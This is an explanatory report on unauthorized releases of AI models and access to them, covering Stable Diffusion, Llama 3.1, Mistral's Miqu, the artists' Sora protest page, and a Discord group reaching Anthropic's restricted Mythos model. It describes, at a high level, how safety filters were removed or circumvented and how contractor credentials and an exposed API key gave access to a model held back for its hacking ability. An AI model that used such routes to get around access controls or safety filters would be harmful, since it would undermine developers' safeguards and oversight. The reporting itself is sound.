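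The leak took away Stability AI's control over access to the weights for a few weeks at most, and the company still released version 1.0 in July. The leak could also have hurt the company's paid services, which offered the model while other businesses had no license to use it commercially. But a business that built a product on a leaked copy would have taken a legal risk to gain a few weeks. The leak didn't spoil the public's first impression of the model either, since anyone could already try version 0.9 on Clipdrop.

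### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

By 2024 Meta was publishing its Llama models openly, and it was due to release the largest yet, with 405 billion weights, on July 23. A GenAI360 newsletter sent that day, *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, reported that someone had allegedly leaked the model on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before.

The copy can't be tied to any recipient, and it may not have been an early-access leak. Some outside companies probably had the model early. IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* announced that IBM's customers could use it on the day of release, which would have been hard to arrange without preparation. But a Meta employee could have leaked the file, or someone could have uploaded it too soon by mistake.

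The model's test scores leaked at the same time (Dataconomy, 2024), which makes the story harder to follow. The financial news site Longport traced "the leak" to a Microsoft page on GitHub, but it mentions the scores and the weights so close together that it is unclear which it meant, though the scores fit better. Even if the page belonged to Microsoft, that would not show that the weights came from there.

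Hardly anyone could have gained much from having this file a day early. At two bytes per weight it takes up 810 gigabytes, which would take about 18 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection. By then the official copy was nearly out. Running the model at that precision would also have taken more than ten 80-gigabyte data-center processors, whereas Stable Diffusion needed a single home graphics card.

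Meta did not lose a safeguard through the early copy either. In Meta's results, reproduced by Notebookcheck, a separate filter called Llama Guard greatly reduced dangerous answers when it screened both users' prompts and the model's replies. People who downloaded the official weights could leave out the filter as easily as people with the early copy.

The leak meant Meta lost the chance to announce the model first. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second among the 67 it was tracking at the time of release, and Meta would presumably have liked to break that news itself. Instead, the news came out through the leaked scores, which anyone could read without downloading 810 gigabytes. The early publicity was at least good, since Dataconomy said the model had a lot of potential.

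### When the release is not certain

All three developers kept to their release plans, so the leaks look harmless in hindsight. But a recipient who leaks a model because "it's coming out anyway" can't know in advance that the developer will keep to its plan. Plans can change, as they did for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the successor to the version released in August 2022.

Users had been expecting version 1.5 for weeks when Mostaque explained the delay in the October session. The developers had asked for more time because of what Mostaque called "edge cases of danger", and Stability AI was taking legal advice. Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, had publicly attacked the company over its models. The company was considering which training data to use for later versions to avoid the worst output. Unlike the safety checker, this would change the weights themselves, though Mostaque conceded that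 users could train a model to produce what its makers had left out.

Runway ended the wait by publishing version 1.5 itself. According to julien-c's notice in *Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI called this a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take the model down. Runway's chief executive, writing under the name Cris, denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew the request. The dispute was between partners over who could release their joint work, and no recipient had broken any terms. But if a tester had posted the file in early October, the developers would also have lost the time they had asked for.

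That time might not have mattered much by then. Version 2.0 followed in November, barely three months after the first release (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). According to Fortune (2023), the November update removed the ability to make explicit images after reports of celebrity nudes, but users could get around this because the code was public. They could also keep using an older version. One commenter in the dispute over version 1.5 argued that holding it back made little sense once people had 1.4, and Mostaque had said that the new version wasn't a big improvement.

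The time to hold something back was August 2022, before anyone outside had the weights. By then the developers had already decided to publish the model, which made fake nudes very easily. A leak in those weeks could have done lasting damage if they had still been deciding.

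## How did a customer's employee come to leak Mistral's Miqu model?

In late January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face with almost no explanation. A few days later Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris startup Mistral AI, confirmed that it was one of the company's older models and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Neither Meta nor Stability AI had been as specific about the source of their leaks.

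### Days of guessing

VentureBeat dates the upload to about January 28. An anonymous user, possibly the uploader, posted a link on 4chan the same day, and test results soon spread on X. The model's page had few details beyond the fact that Miqu used Mistral's prompt format, the markers for where an instruction begins and ends. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

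Many people hoped Miqu was Mistral Medium, the company's best model at the time. Willison had noted in December that Medium was closed and that Mistral described it as competitive with GPT-4. According to AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a digest of AI discussion groups, others suspected Miqu was a fine-tuned Llama 2 or a distillation of Medium, meaning a model trained to imitate Medium's answers.

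According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, some people thought that Mistral itself had leaked the model. They had some reason to think so, since in December Mistral had released Mixtral, its strongest open model, as an 87-gigabyte torrent and published a full description only three days later.

None of the early clues could settle whether Miqu was a leaked Mistral model. Anyone can adopt Mistral's prompt format, and a model distilled from Mistral Medium would also produce similar text. The weights themselves were better evidence but hard to interpret. AI News links to posts by a user called nisten, who printed statistics of what appears to be Miqu's weights and concluded that it had Mixtral's architecture. Nisten then called this a "false alarm" and decided that someone had built the model from duplicated layers.

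Benchmark scores kept people excited about Miqu. TechBriefly (2024) reproduced a January 30 post by a user called N8 Programs, who had run Miqu on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges the emotions of people in a dialogue. Miqu scored 83.5, above Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. But Second State, a company that makes software for running models, quoted a user who found Miqu just behind Medium on MT-Bench, which grades answers in short conversations.

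Other testers were less impressed. On German data-protection exams for company employees, Miqu answered 17 of 18 multiple-choice questions correctly, while Mixtral and GPT-4 got all of them right. It also did not follow an instruction to reply only with "OK" when given information. A Slashdot commenter on *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* called it a "middle of the road 70b model" that refused too many requests.

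### What Mensch confirmed

On January 31, Mensch wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

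Mensch added that this training finished the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B. Mistral dates that release to September 27, 2023, so Miqu was four months old when it leaked.

Some coverage claimed more than Mensch had said. Slashdot called the model new and open source in its headline, but Mensch had called it old, and Mistral had not released it under any license. AI News said Miqu was "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint", meaning a version saved partway through Medium's training, but Mensch had not mentioned Medium in his statement. The two models may have shared training data, which would explain why they gave similar answers, but Mensch did not say so.

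Researchers later confirmed the link to Llama 2 from the weights alone. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights should be no more similar than chance would produce, whereas a model that starts from another's weights keeps traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests for such traces. The tests worked even on a model derived from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own total. They also showed that Miqu derives from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. This supports Mensch's account of how Mistral made the model, but his account of who leaked it still relies on his word alone.

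### How 140 gigabytes became 44

At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, too much to fit on a single 80-gigabyte data-center processor. They take up about 44 gigabytes at 5 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Quantization saves this space by rounding. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, while 5 bits can represent only 32. If a small block of weights lies between −0.31 and 0.31, the quantizing program can divide that range into 32 evenly spaced levels, 0.02 apart, and store only the number of the nearest level for each weight. A weight of 0.137 becomes 0.13. The program also has to record the range for each block, so real files are somewhat larger than the simple calculation gives.

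Each weight is now slightly wrong, but a model's answer depends on billions of them, and many of the small errors cancel out. Some error remains, and users who compared Miqu at 2, 4 and 5 bits agreed that more bits gave better results. Still, N8 Programs had obtained the EQ-Bench score of 83.5 with a 4-bit version.

At 44 gigabytes, the model fit in the memory of a high-end laptop. A 4-bit version could run on two gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. AI News describes users comparing speeds on a MacBook with Apple's M3 Max chip, a desktop Mac and machines with Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. Plenty of hobbyists already owned this kind of expensive hardware.

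After LLaMA leaked, outsiders took about a week to produce the 4-bit versions that ran well on a laptop. Miqu was already quantized when it leaked, and llama.cpp, the program Gerganov had written for LLaMA, could run it. It isn't clear who quantized Miqu. Mistral may have delivered a compact version so the customer could use cheaper machines, or the customer's staff may have made one themselves.

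### Converting it back

A quantized file is good for running a model but awkward for fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning tools generally expect 16-bit weights. Within days a user called 152334H had converted the 5-bit version back to 16 bits. The new file was again about 140 gigabytes, and 152334H warned that users "may need many gpus" to run it.

Conversion can't restore the precision that rounding removed, though Labonne called the result "a good unquantized version". The weight that went from 0.137 to 0.13 is still 0.13 but takes up more space. As far as anyone knows, the full-precision original never leaked.

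152334H checked the conversion by giving both versions the same prompt, a request for "high camp" prose about a catgirl. The answers matched for the first 22 words and then differed. 152334H called the match rough. The converted model scored 74% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to astronomy, and 70% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Other people built on this version. One fine-tuned model, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, slightly above N8 Programs' score for Miqu. AI News also listed a score of 84.5 for Miqu itself, so the extra training may have made almost no difference on this test.

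People also used Miqu in merges, which combine the weights of existing models, usually without further training. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* is a merge of Miqu with itself. Its maker took three overlapping stretches of the model's 80 layers (1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80) and stacked them into a model of 120 layers. In the credits, the maker thanks Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model" and recommends the company's newer official ones.

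152334H tried to stop this by adding a "NOMERGE" license to the converted model, which forbade merging it without permission. By April 2025, the model's Hugging Face page listed 50 merges and 25 fine-tuned models. Some of the merges may have predated the license or had permission, but someone who republishes a leaked model is in a weak position to set conditions for its use.

### Why a customer had the file

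Mistral had intended from the start to let businesses run its models themselves. Mistral AI's *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024), a copy of the company's 2023 pitch to investors, criticized OpenAI and its competitors for serving secret models only through an API. The memo objected that customers had to send valuable business data and sensitive user data to a "black-box model", usually in a public cloud. Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, reported the same argument from the pitch. According to The Decoder, Mistral instead proposed to license its best models and let customers run them on private clouds or their own devices.

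The early customers' projects show why this could appeal to them. When Mistral 7B came out, Tim Smith reported that Mistral had four clients and was concentrating on tasks such as searching documents, summarizing internal communications and writing personalized marketing. A company that uses AI to search its contracts or its staff's messages may not want to send them to a startup's servers, and to keep them on its own machines, it has to run the model there too.

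This arrangement protects the customer's secrets but puts the developer's at risk. Someone on the customer's staff needs access to the model file to install it, and a person with ordinary access can usually copy it. A customer can reduce the risk by limiting access to a few administrators and blocking large transfers out of the network, although a 44-gigabyte copy would still fit on an ordinary USB stick. Mistral has not said whether this customer took either precaution.

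### A contract with the wrong party

Applicants for LLaMA had accepted Meta's terms themselves. A business customer signs the contract as a company and then decides which employees work with the model. Those employees may never have read the contract.

Suppose Mistral licenses a model to an insurer, and an engineer there posts it online. Mistral can enforce the contract against the insurer, end the license or claim damages. The insurer can discipline or dismiss the engineer for breaking its rules. Mistral may also have a direct legal claim against the engineer, for instance over trade secrets, but it would probably need the insurer's help to find out who copied the file and when. The insurer has reason to be careful about helping, because the evidence might show that its own security was poor.

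A developer can ask for terms that require the customer to name everyone with access, train them and record who opens the file. They make a leak less likely and easier to investigate. But they also make the product harder to sell, particularly for a young company with four clients, and the customer still has to supervise its own staff.

Mensch's phrase "distributed quite openly" suggests that Mistral had not guarded this model closely. The phrase is hard to reconcile with a release to "a few selected customers", unless Mensch meant that Mistral had been relaxed about how those customers handled the model.

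### A joke instead of a takedown

Mensch left a comment on the leaker's page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral did not publicly ask Hugging Face to remove Miqu, and The Decoder saw no sign that the company planned to have it removed. By contrast, Meta had sent takedown notices after the LLaMA leak, and Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to remove copies of Stable Diffusion XL 0.9.

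Mensch did not explain the decision, but a takedown would have achieved little by then because users had downloaded the model and 152334H had already published a converted copy. Mistral was also about to replace the model. Mensch ended his statement on X by saying that the company had made good progress since, and Mistral released Mistral Large on February 26, four weeks after the leak.

The leak was good publicity too. People had spent several days comparing an old Mistral model with GPT-4, and VentureBeat took Mensch's closing "stay tuned!" as a hint that Mistral's next model might match GPT-4. Mistral had built its name on open models and surprise torrents, so it would have looked foolish threatening hobbyists over this leak. It also avoided a public quarrel with a paying customer.

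The leak may still have cost Mistral sales, because the company was selling access to Medium and Miqu offered something close to it for free. Businesses had good reason to avoid a model without a license, so the lost sales were probably small, though Mistral has published no estimate.

Mistral kept giving customers its weights after the leak. Mistral Large was available only through the API when it came out (Willison, 2024, *Mistral Large*), but the same had been true of Medium before the leak. In May 2025 the company released Mistral Medium 3, which the public could not download but customers could run on their own machines with four or more graphics processors (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). A customer's employee could therefore leak a much newer model than Miqu.

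### What Mistral has not said

Neither the customer nor the employee is publicly known. Smith's report named one of Mistral's four clients from September 2023, but nothing connects that company to the leak, and Mistral may have gained other early-access customers by January. It is also unknown whether the employee lost their job or the customer paid anything.

The motive is also uncertain. Mensch called the employee "over-enthusiastic", which may have been a polite way to spare the customer. The leaker gave no reason on their own page. There is no sign that anyone asked for money, which fits Mensch's version but would also fit an employee who wanted attention or had a grudge.

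Mensch knew within days that the leak came from a customer's employee. Mistral could have traced the file to a company if each customer's copy had a different watermark, but Mensch said only that the file had a watermark, not that Mistral had used it to identify anyone. With so few customers, Mistral might also have found the source by asking each of them, or the employee might have confessed.

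## Why did artists open OpenAI's Sora to the public?

On November 26, 2024, a group that included some of the artists testing Sora opened it to the public to protest how OpenAI ran its early-access program. Sora was OpenAI's model for making short videos from written descriptions. The company had announced it in February 2024 and had since let several hundred artists use it for free through the program. The group explained its reasons at length on the same web page that gave the public access, and many members signed their names.

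### Three hours on Hugging Face

The group put its page on Hugging Face under the name "PR-Puppets". Visitors typed a description and got back a clip of up to 10 seconds at up to 1080p (full high definition). According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the developer Tibor Blaho read the page's code and found that it sent visitors' requests directly to Sora's API with a fixed set of credentials. Blaho also thought the page was probably using a "turbo" version of the model, which is consistent with OpenAI's announcement of Sora Turbo two weeks later.

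Word spread on X, where one user told others to hurry because OpenAI could shut the page down at any time, and long queues formed. After about three hours, OpenAI cut off access for every artist in the program, and the page stopped working. Jake Elwes, an artist who helped organize the protest, later reported in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) that users made 217 videos in total, a little more than one a minute.

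TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* puts the shutdown on Wednesday morning, but *Fortune* had already reported it in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024), which is dated 5 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday.

The code on Hugging Face only ran the web page, and Sora's weights never left OpenAI. Some coverage made the leak sound larger than it was. Artnet's *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* said the artists had leaked Sora's code, and TechRadar's *The OpenAI Sora protest is just a taste of what’s coming* said they had leaked "the full Sora".

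OpenAI's filters probably stayed in place too, since visitors to the page could not remove anything from the company's servers. Elwes complained that the program was "safety taped", which suggests that the testers' version had filters. None of the reports mention serious misuse during the three hours.

### Who took part

News reports confused the artists OpenAI had invited, the people who opened the model, and the people who later signed the letter.

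*Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, an open letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, puts the number of invited artists at about 300. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety report it published with the finished product, gives a similar figure of more than 300 early users in over 60 countries.

The Washington Post reported that about 20 people were behind the protest, and Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* repeated that figure. Shibu's *Testers Leak OpenAI's New AI Video Generator* gives 16. The published letter lists 17 names, one of them a pair of artists, followed by "other anonymous Sora testers", so 20 is a reasonable estimate.

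Some of the 20 may not have had access to Sora. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers* said only that the group included at least two members of the program. Elwes describes the participants as "artists and activists" and says an anonymous "hacktivist" helped organize the letter, which had 15 editors. The page needed only one working credential, and the group has not said whose it used.

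Anyone could add their name to the letter afterward, and more than 630 people had done so by Wednesday morning, according to Quartz. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) described them as "more than 600 artists", which could suggest that 600 testers had revolted. The program had only about half that many people, so at least about half of the signers were outsiders. Signing the letter also did not involve sharing access to Sora.

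### Free testers and good publicity

The artists said that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" and then used them mainly for advertising. They called this "art washing", meaning that their participation made Sora look like something artists wanted and found useful. They also objected that hundreds of people were finding bugs, giving feedback and experimenting unpaid for a company worth $150 billion, while a competition would select only a few to have their films screened. They considered the screenings a very small reward compared with the publicity OpenAI was getting.

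Their other main complaint, according to the letter, was that OpenAI's team had to approve every output before a tester could share it. Such a rule would let the company publish the most flattering clips and hold back the failures. It would also make criticism difficult, because critics of a video generator need to show what it gets wrong.

Elwes and colleagues said that they were not against AI as an artistic tool, and that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had been. They recommended four video generators that artists could run themselves: CogVideoX, Mochi 1, LTX Video and Pyramid Flow. They acknowledged that many artists lacked the hardware or skills to run these, and asked the makers of such tools to pay artists fairly for their help.

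OpenAI's safety report, published 13 days after the protest, supports the claim that the artists' work was valuable. OpenAI wrote that the early users had made more than 500,000 requests over nine months, an average of about 1,700 each, and that what it learned from them had improved the model's behavior and safeguards. For example, after artists explained how a visible watermark got in the way of their work, OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without one, though the files still carry hidden data about their origin. The company also concluded that a tool for artists had to be more flexible than ChatGPT about some sensitive subjects.

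There is also evidence for the publicity complaint. In March 2024, a month after announcing Sora, OpenAI published videos that artists and directors had made with it, including *Air Head*, a short film by the Toronto group Shy Kids. However, the protesters gave no example in their letter of OpenAI using a tester's name or work against that person's wishes, and Shy Kids may have welcomed the attention.

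In the later account, Elwes added a justification that the letter only touches on. Elwes asked why artists should treat OpenAI's intellectual property as off limits if OpenAI does not treat theirs that way. OpenAI says it trained Sora partly on publicly available data, much of it from web crawls, so artists who publish online have reason to wonder whether their work was included. But this is an argument for retaliating against the company, which would apply equally to someone who had never joined the program, and it doesn't show that the program itself was unfair.

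### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that "participation is voluntary, with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool." The company said it had been glad to give the artists free access and would keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programs. In return, according to The Decoder, it asked them only to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during development. OpenAI had also appointed its first artist in residence, Alexander Reben, according to Artnet.

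On these terms, an artist could accept the invitation, make videos for months and never send OpenAI any feedback, which is unusual for unpaid labor. The access was also worth money. When Sora went on sale in December 2024, the plan with the most generous limits cost $200 a month, or $1,800 for nine months, and the testers had Sora before anyone could buy it.

The voluntary terms only partly address the complaint about unpaid work, because OpenAI could learn from testers who never filed a bug report. OpenAI used data from the artists' phase as one of three sources of test prompts for checking whether Sora blocked nudity, violence and deceptive election content, so an artist's ordinary use of the model could contribute to its safety testing.

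The term "red teamer" may also have caused some of the resentment. When OpenAI advertised for red teamers in 2023, it offered to pay them. OpenAI describes Sora's red teamers separately from its artists, though some people may have belonged to both groups. The red teamers worked in nine countries and tested more than 15,000 generated videos, starting in September 2024. If OpenAI did tell artists that they would be red teamers, as the letter claims, they could reasonably have expected to be treated like other red teamers.

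The central question in the dispute is whether early access is a fair exchange for what a company learns from it. It may well be for an artist who wants to make films with Sora, but access is worth much less to one who wants to investigate and criticize the model if OpenAI has to approve the results.

### Did OpenAI have to approve every video?

OpenAI did not address the approval rule in its statements to the press, but another tester contradicted the protesters on this point. Writing in the Italian design magazine Domus, an "alpha artist" recalled in *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024) being free to publish any work that respected intellectual property rights.

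The program's contract is not public, so it's hard to say who was right. The rules may have changed over the nine months, or the *Domus* writer may have got approval so easily that it didn't feel like a restriction. The contract could also have required approval indirectly, through a broad duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's published contract excerpts for safety assessors treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. If the artists' contract had a similar clause, they would have needed permission to show anyone a clip, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it asked only for responsible use and confidentiality.

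Artnet reached one of the protesters, who was at first willing to take questions. The magazine asked whether OpenAI had the legal right to stop the group from sharing their videos, whether they feared repercussions, and whether a public release would meet their objections. The group decided not to answer and referred the magazine back to the letter.

### Testers who disagreed

The *Domus* writer shared many of the protesters' views, and even thought that all generative AI should be open source, but found OpenAI's terms "more than fair". Testers got a remarkable tool before other professionals did and had no duty to report bugs or promote the company. The prizes in the internal competition were low, at around $1,500, but nobody had to enter. The writer entered, and valued the money less than showing work next to talented artists, traveling at OpenAI's expense and being associated with a leading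 AI company. Such exposure can help a little-known artist, though several of the protesters may have needed it less.

The writer also criticized the protest's timing, arguing that the "rebel" artists had enjoyed the same benefits for months and gave them up only a few weeks before Sora's release, when early access was about to lose its value. This is a fair point if the artists knew when the release was coming. In their letter they called it only "possible", though there were already reports that a faster version was on its way.

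The *Domus* writer could not afford the hardware needed to use open tools professionally, so following the protesters' advice would have meant giving up AI video. The writer wanted artists to press for lower prices, student discounts and more transparency, and to ask OpenAI not to let the military use its technology.

The musician André Allen Anjos, who performs as RAC, was another tester who did not join the protest. According to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024), Anjos said that most of the artists were "excited about being involved" but that an NDA prevented him from saying much more. The NDA therefore hampered a tester who was defending the program, and it also makes it hard to judge how common either opinion was. The 280 or so testers who stayed out of the protest may have been content, or they may have agreed with the complaints but not wanted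 to lose their access or break a contract.

Boucher (2024), who was not in the program, had some sympathy for the protesters but was mostly puzzled by them. In *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter*, a post on a personal blog, Boucher wrote that a company inviting artists to try its product early obviously wants publicity, and that software companies have long relied on unpaid work by their users. Boucher therefore asked why the artists had signed up, but still wanted companies to find ways to pay artists and to listen to them.

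The protesters would presumably answer that OpenAI described the program differently when it invited them. "Creative partner" does suggest more than someone who supplies clips for approval. Without the original invitation, outsiders can't tell whether the artists were misled or expected too much. The artists could have left quietly once they were disappointed, but then OpenAI would have lost a few testers and the public would have heard nothing about the program.

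### What the protest cost

The three hours of public access used very little of OpenAI's computing power. The public made 217 videos, about an eighth as many as the average tester had requested since the program began. The leak had a larger effect on the company's control over its publicity. OpenAI had shown only selected clips since February, and now strangers were posting whatever they had made. It also had to explain to reporters why some of its testers were calling themselves puppets. According to Tech.co, The Washington Post called the episode "unusual" because companies tightly control what early testers say and harsh criticism rarely becomes public.

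Some of the publicity was good for OpenAI, though. One of the users Goldman quoted wrote, "And the results are incredible!" By opening Sora to the public for an afternoon, the protesters gave it the kind of unpaid advertising they had objected to providing.

OpenAI paused access for all of the roughly 300 artists, including those who had not agreed to the protest. For each person who took part, about 14 others lost access, and some may have been in the middle of a project. The company said it paused access while it looked into what had happened. Blocking the credential on the protest page would have stopped that page, but some of the protesters were anonymous, and another tester could have put up a new page with a different credential. Pausing everyone's access was the safe choice while OpenAI did not know who was involved.

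OpenAI called the pause temporary, and it is not publicly known when the artists got their access back. The pause mattered for at most 13 days to those who could buy a subscription when Sora came out. Testers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area could not replace their early access as easily, because the first release excluded those places.

Elwes wrote that the protesters chose to "burn their tokens", giving up access to Sora and any future OpenAI program. They also took a legal risk by breaking the confidentiality that OpenAI had asked for, many of them under their own names. No lawsuit against them is publicly known.

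An open letter alone would have spared the other artists, but it would probably have reached far fewer people. Newspapers and technology sites covered the leak of one of the year's most eagerly awaited AI products, and nearly all of them quoted the letter, so the protest was very effective at publicizing the complaint.

There is much less evidence that the leak changed anything at OpenAI. The company did not announce pay for testers or a new rule about sharing their work. In its first reply, it promised to continue its existing grants and events, which the artists had considered insufficient. The watermark decision did follow from artists' feedback, but OpenAI attributed it to nine months of ordinary use, and it had nothing to do with pay or approval. OpenAI also continued to use early testers, and when Sora came out, a small group was still trying a feature for making videos of real people.

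Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, found the protest "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had begun by promising to share its research with everyone. He told Goldman that one would celebrate what the artists had done in light of that original mission. Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI, would probably disagree.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 9, 2024. This version could make videos of up to 20 seconds, twice the limit on the protesters' page. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes a basic plan with up to 50 low-resolution videos a month and a more expensive one with ten times as much use. There is no sign that the protest sped up or delayed the release, which people had expected in November.

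The release removed one of the artists' complaints without OpenAI having to concede anything. Subscribers could publish videos under the company's ordinary usage policies, without OpenAI approving each one first. They were also paying customers, so they weren't unpaid testers in quite the same sense, although OpenAI still planned to learn from how they used the product.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a second version that also generated dialogue and sound effects, along with a new app, which reached the top of the US App Store. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The model used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and OpenAI wanted to focus on fewer products. The research team would work on simulating the physical world for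 robotics, a spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). OpenAI did not cite the dispute with the artists as a reason for the shutdown.

The website and app closed on April 26, 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the closing date for the API. Artists who had built their work around Sora had to find another tool. The letter had recommended open models, and no company could switch off a copy on an artist's own machine.

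In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a plan to bring Sora back, and *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, summarized the details. OpenAI was negotiating with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers, founded by the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the investor Sujay Jaswa and Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. The startup would adapt the model and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would get a share of the company. They had not yet decided whether the startup would receive Sora's weights.

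## How did outsiders reach Anthropic's restricted Claude models in 2026?

In April 2026, a small group on the chat service Discord got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and kept quiet about it, unlike the artists who opened Sora and announced what they had done. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it thought hackers could do serious damage with it. In June, reports appeared that someone was selling access to what looked like its successor, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

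### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, less than two weeks after its unsecured data store revealed the model's existence. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarizes why the company restricted it. In tests, Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack), including one that combined four flaws to break out of a browser's protective layers. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and had a finished exploit by morning.

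According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's hacking skill came from its general training in coding, reasoning and working independently, even though Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks.

The same skill is useful for repairing software, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, an early-access program for organizations that could use Mythos to fix their own code before a comparable model became widely available. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for the model. The model's price was $25 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

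SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites reports that two US government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, were also using the model, and that the Treasury wanted it.

By late April, there were signs that defenders were benefiting from Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. OpenAI's Sam Altman criticized how Anthropic presented the model, calling it "fear-based marketing."

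In early June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organizations to roughly 200, adding some whose software supports hospitals, power and water. By then, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Reuters figures in VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions*.

### The group on Discord

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. The reporters had seen documents and spoken to one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Slashdot's post of the same title quotes more of the article.

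The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. One member had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had permission to use some of those models. According to the source, the group reached Mythos by combining this person's access with details about Anthropic's systems exposed in a data breach at another company.

The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not to cause damage. Members used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and avoided cybersecurity work to make Anthropic less likely to notice them. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

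The group's use of Mythos was a leak of access but also partly an intrusion, because the contractor had permission to use Anthropic models but apparently not this one. In the Sora case, the artists had permission to use the model and shared it with people who did not.

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Screenshots are easy to fake, but the live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model at the time. It doesn't show what members had typed into the model over the previous two weeks, or how many of them had used it. The claims about that period, including the reassuring one about hacking, came from one person who had a reason to make the group look harmless.

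Anthropic confirmed much less at the time. A spokesperson told reporters that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos through one of its "third-party vendor environments" (systems at an outside supplier). The company said it had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026) carried the same statement about the investigation. The spokesperson did not confirm that the access had happened, or say when it began or who was responsible.

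Other sites soon added details. Rankiteo's *Anthropic and Microsoft* (2026), an online incident summary, listed shared contractor accounts and exposed API keys among the causes. It cited an "Anthropic Incident Disclosure" dated April 21, but Anthropic's statement to reporters mentioned neither cause. Schappert's *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (2026) dated the access to February, two months before Anthropic announced the model.

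### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic gave a fuller account on August 14 in a report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic found after an outside tip in April that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. (Data-labeling vendors supply workers who rate and annotate material for training AI.) The contractors had used the key to run models outside their assigned work.

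The route had been open for several weeks and had given access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The company said nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks.

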